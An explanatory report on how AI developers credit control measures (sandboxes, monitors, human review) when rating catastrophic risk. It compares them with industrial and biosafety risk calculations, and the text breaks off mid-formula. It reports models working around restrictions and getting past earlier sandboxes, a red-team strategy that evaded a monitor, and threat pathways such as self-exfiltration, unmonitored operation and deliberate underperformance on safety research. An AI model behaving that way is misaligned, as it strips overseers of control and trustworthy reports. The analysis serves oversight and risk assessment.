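# How much credit should AI control and containment measures earn in lowering risk ratings?

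## What does it mean for a safety measure to earn credit in a risk rating?

Companies that build advanced AI systems publish risk ratings, which are judgements of how much risk those systems pose. A rating can be a number but is more often a phrase. For example, in August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, raised its rating for one class of hazard from "very low" to "low" after several security incidents, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026).

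A risk rating draws on evidence about what an AI system can do and how it tends to behave, and about the safeguards around it. Suppose a model can break into computer networks, but its developer runs it only in a closed environment where software monitors its actions and staff check them. Considering only the model's ability would give an alarming rating, while assuming the safeguards were perfect would give one close to zero. The right rating is somewhere in between, depending on how much protection the safeguards provide.

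### Inherent risk, residual risk and credit

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. Inherent risk is the risk with no safeguards in place. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes it, in its glossary entry *Inherent Risk*, as the risk to an organisation before management does anything specific to change its severity. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied, and NIST's *residual risk* entry defines it the same way. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, commits the company to analysing the "leftover risk" after its mitigations, which means residual risk.

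Credit is the factor by which an assessor lowers a risk estimate to account for a safeguard. If a system would cause ten harmful events a year with no safeguards, and an assessor believes that a safeguard stops nine of every ten, the safeguard earns a credit of ten and the residual risk is one event a year. The credit can differ from the actual protection, which depends on the safeguard and the people who run it. A residual rating published alone doesn't show how much it depends on credit. "Very low" might describe a harmless system with weak safeguards or a dangerous one with strong safeguards, but only the dangerous system's rating would be far too low if the safeguards turned out to be poor.

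Several kinds of safeguard can earn credit. Containment means barriers that keep a hazard, biological or digital, inside a bounded space. The University of North Carolina's *Biological Safety Manual* counts laboratory practices and protective equipment as parts of containment, alongside physical barriers. The digital counterpart is the sandbox, an isolated computing environment meant to stop an AI system from affecting anything outside it, for instance by cutting off internet access. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) also includes in its definition the means to watch the system, intervene and keep evidence of what happened. Monitoring is automated or human review of what an AI system does, to detect and stop harmful actions. AI control is the general name for safeguards meant to keep an AI system from causing serious harm even if it tries to. Such safeguards would let an organisation use a model that,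 in the terms of *AI Integrity* (2026), may be compromised.

### The multiplication formula

The simplest way to turn safeguards into a number comes from chemical plants, where engineers use a method called layer of protection analysis. According to AIChE, the American Institute of Chemical Engineers, a conference in 1997 produced agreement that somebody should write the method up, and the book followed in 2001. The calculation needs an estimate of how often trouble starts and an estimate of how often each safeguard fails to stop it:

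**yearly frequency of harm = yearly demands × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ**

A demand is an occasion when the safeguards have to work. In a chemical plant, it might be a pump failure that raises the pressure. For an AI system, it is an attempt at a harmful action. Demands grow with use, so a company that runs twice as many copies of the same agent should expect about twice as many. They are also hard to count, because an attempt that gets past every safeguard and leaves no visible damage will be missing from the developer's records.

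Each *p* is a probability of failure on demand, the chance that a safeguard fails when it is needed. The probabilities multiply because harm requires every safeguard to fail on the same occasion. Teaching slides from Purdue University show this as a tree. The initial event reaches the first layer, which either stops it or fails and passes it on to the next, and only the branch on which every layer fails ends in an accident. A safeguard's credit is 1/*p*, so one that fails 1 time in 100 divides the frequency of harm by 100.

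A probability of failure on demand has to include faults that nobody has noticed yet. Suppose a gas alarm breaks without any sign once every five years on average, and a technician tests it every six months. Each fault goes unnoticed for about three months on average, until the next test. The alarm is therefore broken for roughly three months in every sixty, and its probability of failure on demand is about 1 in 20. Monthly tests would lower that to about 1 in 120, so the figure depends on how the alarm is maintained as well as on the alarm itself.

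Engineers also run the calculation backwards. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020), a paper from the UK's Health and Safety Executive, describes how an analyst sets a target frequency for an accident, works out how much risk reduction the target requires, and converts that into the probability of failure on demand that a safety system must achieve. Credit then determines how much more protection a plant has to install.

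### Three safeguards around an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer with little supervision, attempts a harmful unauthorised action 10 times a year. It works inside a sandbox. An automated monitor checks its actions, and a human reviewer checks whatever the monitor lets through. Harm occurs only if all three safeguards fail.

| | Each safeguard fails 1 time in 100 | Each safeguard fails 1 time in 10 |
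|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 | 10 |
| Attempts that get past the sandbox | 0.1 | 1 |
| … and past the monitor | 0.001 | 0.1 |
| … and past the reviewer, causing harm | 0.00001 | 0.01 |
| Average interval between harmful events | 100,000 years | 100 years |

Harm is a thousand times as frequent in the right-hand column, although each safeguard is only ten times worse. Errors in credit multiply just as the credits do. Overrating one safeguard by a factor of ten makes the calculated risk ten times too low, and overrating all three by that much makes it a thousand times too low. In general, overrating *n* safeguards by a factor of *k* makes the result too low by a factor of *k*ⁿ. Miscounting the attempts matters less, since 100 attempts a year instead of 10 would raise the frequency of harm only tenfold. Adding another safeguard lowers the calculated risk, but it also adds another estimate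 that may be wrong.

In the backward calculation, suppose the developer will accept one harmful event in 10,000 years, a frequency of 0.0001 per year. If it credits the sandbox and the monitor with a factor of 100 each, the expected frequency before human review is 0.001, and the reviewer needs to catch only nine attempts in ten. The developer might reasonably choose a light review. But if the sandbox and the monitor each fail 1 time in 10, harm will occur 0.01 times a year, a hundred times the target, even though every safeguard was installed as planned.

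The calculations in both columns hold only if the safeguards fail independently, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the odds that the others fail. If a single fault disabled several safeguards at once, which is called a common-cause failure, harm would be more frequent than the calculated product.

The arrangement is close to what developers are thought to use. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), drawing partly on public material from Anthropic and OpenAI, lists sandboxing, automated monitoring and human audit among the likely safeguards. But its human auditors examine only a minority of cases in depth, while the reviewer in the example looks at every action that reaches them. This difference greatly affects credit. A reviewer who opened a random fifth of the cases would miss at least four in five harmful actions, however good their judgement.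 Their probability of failure on demand would be at least 0.8, so their credit would be at most 1.25.

### Preventing harm, detecting it and limiting it

The formula treats every safeguard as something that stops a harmful action before it takes effect. A sandbox fits that description, because an agent with no route to the internet cannot attack a website. Monitoring fits it when the monitor checks each action before letting it run. A monitor that reads the logs overnight may detect that an agent deleted files hours earlier, but it can't prevent the deletion. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes a similar distinction in its description of internal safeguards, listing "asynchronous monitoring" under one heading and "blocking interventions", including sandboxing, under another.

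The same distinction applies to human oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the phrase "human in the loop" for people who review and approve actions before the system executes them. Auditing a sample of last week's activity is useful, but it doesn't belong in the product of probabilities.

Late detection can still limit the consequences. An engineer who notices the deleted files can restore them from a backup, which reduces the severity of the harm but not its frequency. Detection may also prevent the next attempt. *AI Integrity* points out that an operator who catches a model behaving maliciously can take it out of service, which reduces future demands. An assessor has to count each benefit only once, under either frequency or severity. If an overnight monitor earns a factor of ten for "stopping" harm and a second factor for making harm less severe, the rating counts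 a single effect twice.

### Biosafety levels and AI Safety Levels

Laboratories that handle dangerous microbes had to match barriers to hazards long before AI developers did. The main American guide is *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories (BMBL) 6th Edition*, from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the National Institutes of Health. The guide first appeared in 1984 and remains advisory; its foreword says it is not intended as regulation.

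The guide sorts laboratories into four biosafety levels, each building on the controls of the level below. A BSL-1 laboratory works with microbes that do not consistently make healthy adults ill, such as a harmless strain of *E. coli*, and needs little beyond good bench practice. BSL-2 is for moderate hazards, such as *Staphylococcus aureus*, the example in CDC's training material, and adds precautions such as ventilated cabinets and equipment for decontaminating waste. BSL-3 covers microbes that can cause serious or lethal disease when inhaled, such as the bacterium that causes tuberculosis. ASPR's *Biosafety Levels*, a page from the US health department's preparedness agency, explains that BSL-3 researchers do every experiment inside a cabinet or sealed enclosure and that air flows from the corridor into the laboratory. At BSL-4, the level for Ebola and Marburg viruses, staff either wear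 full-body suits with their own air supply or handle the material in gas-tight cabinets, in an isolated zone or a separate building.

A biosafety level specifies barriers and practices but not the probability that they will fail. The World Health Organization warns in a draft of the fourth edition of its laboratory manual that the risk of a given piece of work depends on the procedure and the competence of the people who carry it out, as well as on the microbe.

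Anthropic's first safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), introduced AI Safety Levels "modeled loosely" on the biosafety levels, with stricter safeguards for more dangerous capabilities. ASL-1 was for systems that plainly posed no risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered models with early signs of dangerous capabilities, and Anthropic placed Claude 2 there. A model reached ASL-3 if access to it would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or if it showed a low level of autonomous ability. The policy left ASL-4 for later. It also adopted the laboratory term "containment". "Containment risks" were those that arose from merely possessing a model, including its theft and its escape during internal use, and "containment measures" governed when the company could safely train one.

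The policy acknowledged from the start that the highest biosafety levels apply to pathogens that exist, while the higher AI Safety Levels referred to systems that nobody had yet built. By 2026 Anthropic had stopped listing controls for future levels because it found such lists too rigid, and it kept the levels as labels for the safeguards it already maintained. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes company frameworks of this type as a foundation for AI laws in California, New York and the European Union.

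This ancestry is one reason to test claims about AI containment against the biological record, but a better reason is that the two fields have a similar task. In both, people put a hazard behind several layers of protection, some engineered and some dependent on staff following procedure, and then cite those layers as grounds for going ahead. Biologists have done this for decades and in many places. Official claims about biological safeguards are also conditional. ASPR says that safeguards can prevent exposures and dramatically reduce laboratory infections "when used properly". Claimed reliability usually assumes proper use, while realized reliability is how often the safeguards worked for the people who had them, under bad conditions as well as good ones. We can measure realized reliability by counting failures.

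Such a count yields a base rate, the observed frequency of failures per unit of exposure, such as a laboratory-year. Fifty laboratories operating for twenty years make a thousand laboratory-years. If each laboratory has 0.00001 dangerous releases a year, as in the left-hand column of the example, the expected total is 0.01, and even one release would be surprising. At the right-hand column's rate of 0.01 a year, the expected total is ten. A single AI developer with three years of operation would most likely see no harmful event at either rate, so it could not tell from its own history which rate applied to it.

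## How do AI developers count safeguards when they rate risk?

OpenAI once published something close to separate inherent and residual ratings. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four dangers: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and a model's ability to act autonomously. OpenAI graded each model low, medium, high or critical for every danger, once before mitigation and once after. It could release a model only if the grade after mitigation was medium or below, and could develop it further only if that grade was high or below.

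A model that scored high before mitigation and medium afterwards could therefore go on sale, and the one-grade drop was the credit for its safeguards. But grades only rank risks, so a drop from high to medium could mean a tenfold reduction in risk or a thousandfold one. The drop also combined the effects of all mitigations, so a reader couldn't separate the effect of monitoring from that of training the model to refuse harmful requests.

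OpenAI abandoned the paired scores when it revised the framework in April 2025, so the public no longer sees a second score. The revision has two capability thresholds, high and critical. A model that reaches the high threshold needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm before release, and one that reaches the critical threshold needs them during development as well. An internal group reviews the evidence for the safeguards and advises the company's leaders. Safeguards earn credit on a pass-or-fail basis, so those that barely pass permit the same release as those that pass easily.

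### Anthropic's pilot report, October 2025

Anthropic publishes long written reports that end in a verbal rating such as "very low", although it says on its scaling policy web page that they "quantify risk across all our deployed models" (Anthropic, 2026).

The first, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, was a practice run. It covered sabotage, meaning harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) called it a risk report because it described the existing level of risk and did not claim to have reached a level fixed in advance, so the safeguards had no target to meet.

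Anthropic (2025) rated the sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 as "very low but not negligible", based on three claims about the model: it was unreliable at complex tasks that took more than tens of minutes, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, and it was unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations. The company cited its monitoring and security, which it called "incomplete but nontrivial", as further support for the rating.

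Monitoring earned credit largely because the model was bad at hiding what it was doing. In one test, researchers gave Opus 4 an ordinary task together with a harmful side task to complete unnoticed. When the model reasoned in writing before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task. Simple monitoring can catch a model like that, but it would deserve less credit against a model that didn't mention the side task. Anthropic acknowledged that a substantial weakening of any one support for its assessment could raise the risk substantially, and its staff could not agree on a numerical estimate. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, agreed that the risk was low (METR, 2025).

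### Four ratings in February 2026

The first full report, in February 2026, covered four kinds of catastrophic risk, mostly from Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave them the following ratings.

| Risk | Rating | Main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by a model | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, limited ability to hide them, monitoring |
| AI that automates research and speeds it up dangerously | Very low | The model is far from able to do this fully |
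| Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Filters and access controls on the stronger models, weaker abilities in the others |
| New types of chemical and biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model cannot yet help enough |

The four ratings use similar words but depend on safeguards to very different degrees. The research rating and the rating for new weapons depend mostly on what the model cannot do, so overestimating the safeguards would affect them little. They can still be wrong for other reasons, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research.

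The rating for known weapons depends far more on safeguards. Opus 4.6 had extensive knowledge of biology and chemistry and was available to the public. The company therefore relied on software that screens requests and answers in real time, rewards for outsiders who find ways around it, and vetting of customers exempted from screening. If the screening were missing for some users, the rating would no longer reflect the risk they posed.

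For sabotage, the February argument resembled the pilot's. Anthropic claimed that its training was unlikely to produce a model with consistent dangerous goals, that its tests had found none in Opus 4.6, and that the model was very unlikely to be able to hide such goals from the tests. Anthropic also claimed that, with monitors running, the model was too weak at hidden reasoning and long-term planning to do much harm.

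Anthropic then went through eight pathways to disaster, such as a model copying itself to an outside server, and graded each reason for reassurance as weak, moderate or strong. It graded the model's lack of inclination to try as strong on three pathways and moderate on five. It graded monitoring and related safeguards as moderate on five and weak on three, and called its safeguards against sabotage "relatively modest". The rating therefore relied more on the belief that the model wouldn't try to cause harm than on the ability to stop it.

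Anthropic's main automated monitor checked at least 10% of the prompts that most employees sent to its coding tool, after the fact. At the 10% minimum, it could reduce the risk from a single harmful step by a factor of no more than about 1.1. Sampling is much more likely to catch a model that repeats harmful steps. If the model took twenty separate harmful steps, the monitor would have about an 88% chance (1 − 0.9²⁰) of checking at least one. Anthropic used the same reasoning, arguing that most disasters would take many steps and that catching a few would prompt it to withdraw or restrict the model. However, it had not tested the monitors from end to end.

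### Claude Mythos Preview and the weaker grades of April 2026

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026), on Claude Mythos Preview, comes closest to calculating risk from the number of demands on the safeguards and the probability that they fail. It divides the risk into how likely the model is to attempt something harmful and how likely the attempt is to succeed despite monitoring and security. The first corresponds to the number of demands and the second to the probability of failure, but the report gives no number for either, so a reader can't multiply them.

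Anthropic rated the overall risk from Mythos Preview "very low, but higher than for previous models". The model was far more capable than Opus 4.6, especially at breaking into computer systems, and employees gave it more freedom. Anthropic regarded it as its best-behaved model yet, but it occasionally worked around restrictions to finish a task. In the April report, Anthropic regraded six of the eight pathways from February, leaving out the two outside the company because few customers had access to the model.

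| Pathway | Unlikely to try: February | Unlikely to try: April | Monitoring: February | Monitoring: April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Strong | Moderate | Weak | Weak |
| Targeted sabotage of safety research | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Planting security flaws in code | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Corrupting the training of later models | Strong | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
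| Copying itself to an outside server | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Weak |
| Running unmonitored inside the company | Moderate | Weak | Weak | Weak |

Five of these grades fell and none rose. On the last pathway, Anthropic added a separate "moderate" grade for its belief that an unmonitored copy would probably do nothing harmful. Even so, by Anthropic's own grades, both good behaviour and monitoring offered less reassurance than before, while the headline rating remained "very low". Anthropic qualified that rating as "higher than for previous models", which doesn't show how much the risk rose.

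The grades fell even though Anthropic had improved its monitoring since February. The monitors now covered most use of the common coding tools, and the company published test results for them. One updated monitor flagged all of a set of artificial transcripts showing dangerous behaviour, and 97% of attempts at a hidden side task by a model that reasoned in writing. But it flagged roughly none of the attacks that used the best strategy a METR staff member had devised in three weeks of looking for weaknesses. So the credit for this monitor depends heavily on whether the model would discover such a strategy. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was unlikely to find one, and conceded that its protections relied significantly on "security by obscurity".

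These monitors checked activity only after it had happened. Anthropic also had sandboxes and software that could stop an action in progress, but it had not tested either against the six pathways. The model had already got past earlier versions of these safeguards while doing harmless work, and Anthropic thought it could probably get past at least one of the current ones. Anthropic credited them with "slightly" reducing the chance that an attack would succeed.

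Late detection can prevent a catastrophe only if there is time to respond, for example because the model needs several attempts. Anthropic argued that a model that attacked once would probably attack again, and offered a short calculation in support. Suppose the model has *n* good opportunities and attacks at each with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its chance of attacking exactly once is

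**n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹**

which is highest when *p* = 1/*n*. Even then, the chance is only 44% for three opportunities, and it falls towards 37% as the number grows. Anthropic concluded that the model would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

The conclusion is correct, but it doesn't establish that a second attack would usually follow a first. With many opportunities and *p* = 1/*n*, the model never attacks in 37% of cases, attacks once in 37%, and attacks more than once in 26%. So when it attacks at all, it attacks only once 58% of the time. If a model with a lower *p* attacked at all, it would be even more likely to attack only once. The argument for repeated attempts holds only for a model that attacks fairly often, and testing is most likely to expose that kind of model before release.

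### From "very low" to "low" in August 2026

The system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, a document that accompanies the models' release, originally described alignment risk as "low" in its summary and "very low" in its body (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic corrected the summary to "very low" on June 25.

On August 14, Anthropic published the risk report that raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations (formerly the sabotage category) to "low" after the security incidents. The report covered events up to July 15. The rating applied to Mythos 5 and an unreleased system called Model 2, both heavily used within the company, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*.

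The argument was more formal than before. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets out its eight main claims and the way they combine. Anthropic split the risk by type of misalignment, meaning behaviour that a reasonable and fully informed person would find clearly objectionable. For each type it then multiplied three quantities:

**risk = probability that the misalignment occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of that harm left unmitigated**

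The last factor is credit turned upside down. Anthropic filled in the formula with words, however.

| Type of misalignment | Before mitigation | Would catastrophic harm be mitigated? |
|---|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing only in narrow circumstances | Expected harm is low, with less confidence | Likely |
| Unknown, appearing in many circumstances | Very unlikely to exist | Somewhat likely |

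Safeguards help least in the bottom row, where the model would be most dangerous. The low risk rating there depends on Anthropic's belief that such a model doesn't exist. thezvi doubts even "somewhat likely", because widespread misalignment that remained unknown would have gone undetected, and people rarely fix problems they haven't found.

The remaining claims concern the models' abilities and the limits of the analysis. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Claim 7 is that the eight pathways cover the important dangers, and Claim 8 is that the risk from deliberately created misalignment is low.

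Anthropic acknowledged in the report that many of its other claims would fail if Claim 1 were false. If the models could hide what they are doing, clean test results would be weaker evidence that they behave well, and monitors would be less likely to catch them when they don't. This ability is therefore a possible common cause of failure, so multiplying the credit for good behaviour by the credit for monitoring would overstate the total.

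Anthropic stated that its arguments about the listed pathways "likely still support a designation of 'very low'" risk, a phrase also quoted in The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but it raised the overall rating because the incidents had made it less certain. That is sensible, since an argument deserves less trust when safeguards fail more often than it predicted. But Anthropic adjusted only the final rating and did not say how much less credit the sandboxes or monitors should now receive, so readers can't tell how much to discount them in the next report.

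The lower rating may also never have been possible. thezvi points out that Claim 8 rates one component of the risk as "low", and the total can't be smaller than one of its parts. He leans towards "medium", but notes that nobody has strictly defined the boundaries between these ratings.

In the same report, Anthropic revised its February rating of weapons risk from "very low" to "low" after disclosing that its screening software had been off for a large group of contractors for eleven months. The February rating had counted the screening as a safeguard, although part of the company's traffic was not being screened.

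### Thresholds and margins elsewhere

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* resembles OpenAI's revised approach. It defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without added protection. When a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which is a structured argument that its mitigations have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. A governance body then decides whether to allow the release. The framework requires a judgement about residual risk but does not assign a reduction factor to each safeguard.

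For models that might deceive their developers, Google DeepMind proposes automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning as an initial safeguard. It expects to need something more once models can reason effectively in ways that people can't follow. Anthropic's Claim 1 depends on the same limit in models' abilities, but Google DeepMind states the limit as a condition on the safeguard. An assessor could therefore withdraw the credit for monitoring once models passed that limit.

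In December 2025, Stelling, Murray, Campos and Papadatos published *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, which compares twelve frameworks with risk management in older safety-critical industries. They scored each framework on 65 criteria covering risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and governance. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored only 52%, so some of the shortfall was common to all twelve frameworks.

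They found that nearly every framework lacked a quantitative risk tolerance, a number for how much risk the company will accept. The scores are for written commitments, and a company may do better or worse in practice. Still, without a tolerance, a developer can't do the backward calculation. If it hasn't decided whether to accept one disaster in a thousand years or one in a million years, it can't work out whether its monitor needs to catch 90% or 99.99% of harmful actions.

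The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025) is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Developers who sign must set out in advance how they will decide whether a risk is acceptable, using measurable tiers defined at least partly by what a model can do. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge the risks acceptable after taking their mitigations into account.

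The code also requires a safety margin that allows for mistakes in the assessment, later improvements in the model, and safeguards that people or models get around or switch off. It gives the historical accuracy of similar assessments as an example of a relevant uncertainty. A company whose earlier ratings had proved too favourable, as in the August correction, would therefore have to leave a wider margin in its next one. For example, if tests suggested that safeguards cut risk by a factor of 100, the developer might count only a factor of 10.

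But the code leaves the size of the margin to the developer, requiring only that it be appropriate. Two companies with identical safeguards and test results could therefore use very different margins and both claim to comply.

### Working out the credit for one safeguard

Words such as "weak" and "moderate" don't specify how much a safeguard reduces risk. Suppose that on one pathway, good behaviour is a moderate reassurance and monitoring a weak one. If "moderate" means a factor of 10 and "weak" a factor of 2, together they reduce the risk by a factor of 20. If the words mean 100 and 10, they reduce it by a factor of 1,000. Both readings fit the published grades, and a reader can't choose between them.

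The April report's monitoring results are the best basis for an estimate. The first stage of the system flags suspicious activity, and the second discards most of the flags to leave researchers a manageable number to read. Anthropic planted five transcripts from an internal exercise among a day's traffic. The updated first-stage monitor flagged all five, and the second stage kept four. Taken at face value, this gives a detection rate of 80%, a probability of failure of 0.2 and a credit of five.

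Five transcripts are too few to establish the figure, and the rate in ordinary use could be much lower. By August, the second stage appeared to be the weak point. thezvi reports that it cut false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two of the tests it also discarded most of the genuine cases the first stage had caught. A developer that quoted only first-stage results would therefore claim more credit than the whole system deserved.

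Even a firm detection rate would not show whether somebody could investigate the flagged activity and reverse the damage in time. Anthropic said in April that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations would do this. Detection was close to zero against the best strategy from the METR exercise, so the credit was about one, which is no credit. The same report therefore supports a credit of five or a credit of one for the same monitor, and the choice between them depends on Anthropic's judgement that the model would not find the strategy by itself.

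## How reliable was biocontainment said to be?

Biologists have published numerical estimates of how much containment lowers risk, whereas AI developers describe this only in words. The best-documented examples come from two American disputes, one over bird flu experiments and the other over a livestock disease laboratory in Kansas. In both, analysts working from much the same facts reached very different risk estimates because they disagreed about how much credit the safeguards deserved.

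### From exposure to outbreak

A containment estimate follows a microbe along the route it would have to take to cause harm. A worker breathes it in, or touches it through a torn glove. The exposure turns into an infection. The infected worker passes the microbe to somebody outside the laboratory, and the disease then spreads too widely for health officials to stop. The calculation has the same form as the one for chemical plants:

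**yearly frequency of outbreaks = exposures per year × chance of infection × chance of escape × chance of wide spread**

Each safeguard earns credit for making a particular step toward an outbreak less likely. Sealed cabinets make exposures rarer, vaccines make infections less likely, and quarantine makes an infected worker less likely to pass the microbe on.

Laboratory workers don't notice every exposure, so analysts tend to start from recorded laboratory-acquired infections instead of exposure counts. But those infections happened in places that had biosafety cabinets, training and often vaccines, so the recorded rate already includes the benefit of those safeguards.

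### The bird flu estimate of 2014

The H5N1 bird flu virus rarely passes between people, but it has killed nearly 60% of people with confirmed infections. Several laboratories altered bird flu viruses so that they could spread through the air between ferrets, hoping to learn which natural strains might start a pandemic. The US government paused new funding for such work from October 2014 until December 2017, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*.

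Two months into the pause, the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the health security specialist Thomas Inglesby published an estimate of the risk in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014). Their first input came from US records on "select agents", the dangerous microbes and toxins that the government regulates. BSL-3 laboratories reported 4 infections between 2004 and 2010 over about 2,044 laboratory-years, a rate of roughly 0.2% per laboratory-year.

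The second input was the chance that an infected worker would set off global spread. One simulation had estimated it at 10% to 20%, and simpler models gave estimates from about 5% to 60%. Multiplying 0.2% by this 5% to 60% range gives a roughly 0.01% to 0.1% chance per laboratory-year that the work would cause a pandemic.

A second set of records pointed to a higher risk. The US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases recorded 3 infections in 634,500 hours of BSL-3 work, or about one for every hundred years of full-time work. On that basis, the chance of a pandemic was 0.05% to 0.6% per full-time worker each year.

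The infection rates came from counts and the chance of global spread from models. Lipsitch and Inglesby called the calculation illustrative. They said the result could be too high because most of the flu work took place in laboratories with more protection than BSL-3 requires, and because they had given no credit for vaccines or antiviral drugs. They said it could be too low because the 2,044 laboratory-years included BSL-2 and BSL-4 laboratories, while the 4 infections came only from BSL-3.

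### Fouchier's reply

Ron Fouchier, a virologist whose group at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam had done some of the ferret experiments, replied in January 2015. He argued in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* that readers could learn little about his laboratory from an average for all BSL-3 laboratories. His staff handled the viruses only inside airtight cabinets with built-in gloves. They worked in pairs with animals and were vaccinated against the virus under study. Anyone who might have been exposed took antiviral drugs and went into quarantine.

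He assigned numbers to these precautions and multiplied them. He concluded that an infection would occur less than once in a million years, and that an infection that spread to someone else would occur "far less frequently than once every 33 billion years". The upper end of his estimate is about 40 million times lower than the upper end of the 2014 estimate. The following steps account for the gap.

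| Step in Fouchier's calculation | Reduces the risk by | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Count only virus infections; the records had none, so take "fewer than one" instead of four | 4 | Official records |
| Count the 10 people with access to his laboratory, against an average of 34 | 3.4 | Official records |
| Airtight cabinets, training, protective equipment, work in pairs | 10 | Assumption |
| Vaccination prevents infection | 2.9 | Studies of flu vaccine in healthy adults |
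| Antiviral drugs prevent infection | 5 | Studies of people exposed to flu |
| A vaccinated and treated worker sheds less virus | 100 | Assumption, with some clinical support |
| Quarantine leaves one contact or none, instead of about 100 | 100 | A contact estimate, and an assumption that staff notice the exposure |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets and spreads less well in people | 2 | Judgement, from ferret experiments |

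The steps that depended mainly on assumption or judgement (laboratory practices, shedding, quarantine and spread in people) multiply to 200,000, compared with about 200 for those that started from records or clinical measurements. Most of the difference between a worrying risk and a negligible one therefore came from numbers that nobody had measured in a laboratory like his.

Fouchier wrote that no exact figure existed for the effectiveness of individual biosafety measures, and that he was assuming the factor of ten. He regarded it as a minimum, and he had some reason to think that other credits were too small. His workers' average antibody level was 987 on a scale where 40 counts as protective against seasonal flu, so the vaccine probably protected them better than it protected the general public.

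### Where the credits overlapped

Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”*, first objected that a record with no infections does not show that the true rate is below one divided by the years observed. The usual 95% upper limit is three divided by the years observed, which here is 3/2,044, or 0.15%, hardly lower than the 0.2% Fouchier wanted to replace. The true limit would be higher still, because many of those laboratory-years came from laboratories that worked with bacteria or at lower biosafety levels.

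They called the factor of ten for laboratory practices "arbitrary" but agreed that the extra precautions deserved some credit. Measuring the factor would have required infection rates from laboratories with and without those precautions. In 2015, even the total number of BSL-3 laboratory-years was not public.

Their next objection was double counting. Many workers in the official records already had vaccines and prompt treatment. If a vaccine prevents 65% of infections and every worker has had it, the recorded infections are the 35% that got through, so multiplying the recorded infection rate by 0.35 credits the vaccine twice. This objection is weaker against Fouchier's own starting point, a record with no virus infections, but it applies fully to any estimate that starts from the recorded 0.2%.

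Lipsitch and Inglesby thought a factor of 5 to 8 was more realistic than 100 for reduced shedding. Clinical data suggested that the antiviral drug cut infectiousness about fivefold. Their best guess for a well-matched vaccine was a further factor of 1.7, although the review of studies they used had found no clear effect. The shedding credit also has a selection problem, because it applies only to workers who became infected despite the vaccine and the drug, and both probably worked least well in those workers.

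Several of the credits also depended on somebody noticing the exposure. A worker who doesn't know about a leak takes no antiviral drug and does not go into quarantine, so an unnoticed exposure is a common-cause failure that defeats both measures. Fouchier credited the two with factors of 5 and 100, or 500 together. If staff miss one exposure in ten, the measures do nothing in those cases and together can reduce the risk only about tenfold, however well they work in the rest.

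Fouchier considered unnoticed exposures unlikely because alarms and visual checks covered the equipment. Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review of biosafety research that found no identified direct cause for most laboratory-acquired infections, suggesting that in many cases nobody had noticed the failure. They also cited three recent incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in which staff had moved dangerous material out of containment, believing it was safe. The people who received such material would have had none of the cabinets, vaccines or drugs for which Fouchier's laboratory was given credit.

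Fouchier repeatedly described his figures as conservative, meaning that the real risk was probably lower. Lipsitch and Inglesby disagreed, because his calculation implied one infection in about 700,000 worker-years, a rate far below any existing estimate for any category of laboratory. They also noted that if adaptation to ferrets is a poor guide to spread in people, the experiments are less dangerous but also less useful for predicting pandemics, which was the purpose of the research.

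Some credit is still justified despite these objections. An assessor who accepted only the factor of ten for laboratory practices and a factor of eight for reduced shedding would divide the 2014 estimate by 80. The chance of a pandemic would then be between 1 in 800,000 and 1 in 80,000 per laboratory-year, which is much lower than the 2014 estimate but still far higher than 1 in 33 billion.

### One laboratory or thirty

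In April 2015 Lynn Klotz of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, argued that the risk of a single laboratory was the wrong quantity to look at. Klotz (2015), in *Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time*, calculated the chance of at least one escape from *n* laboratories over *y* years, where *P* is the chance for one laboratory in one year:

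**chance of at least one escape = 1 − (1 − P)ⁿʸ**

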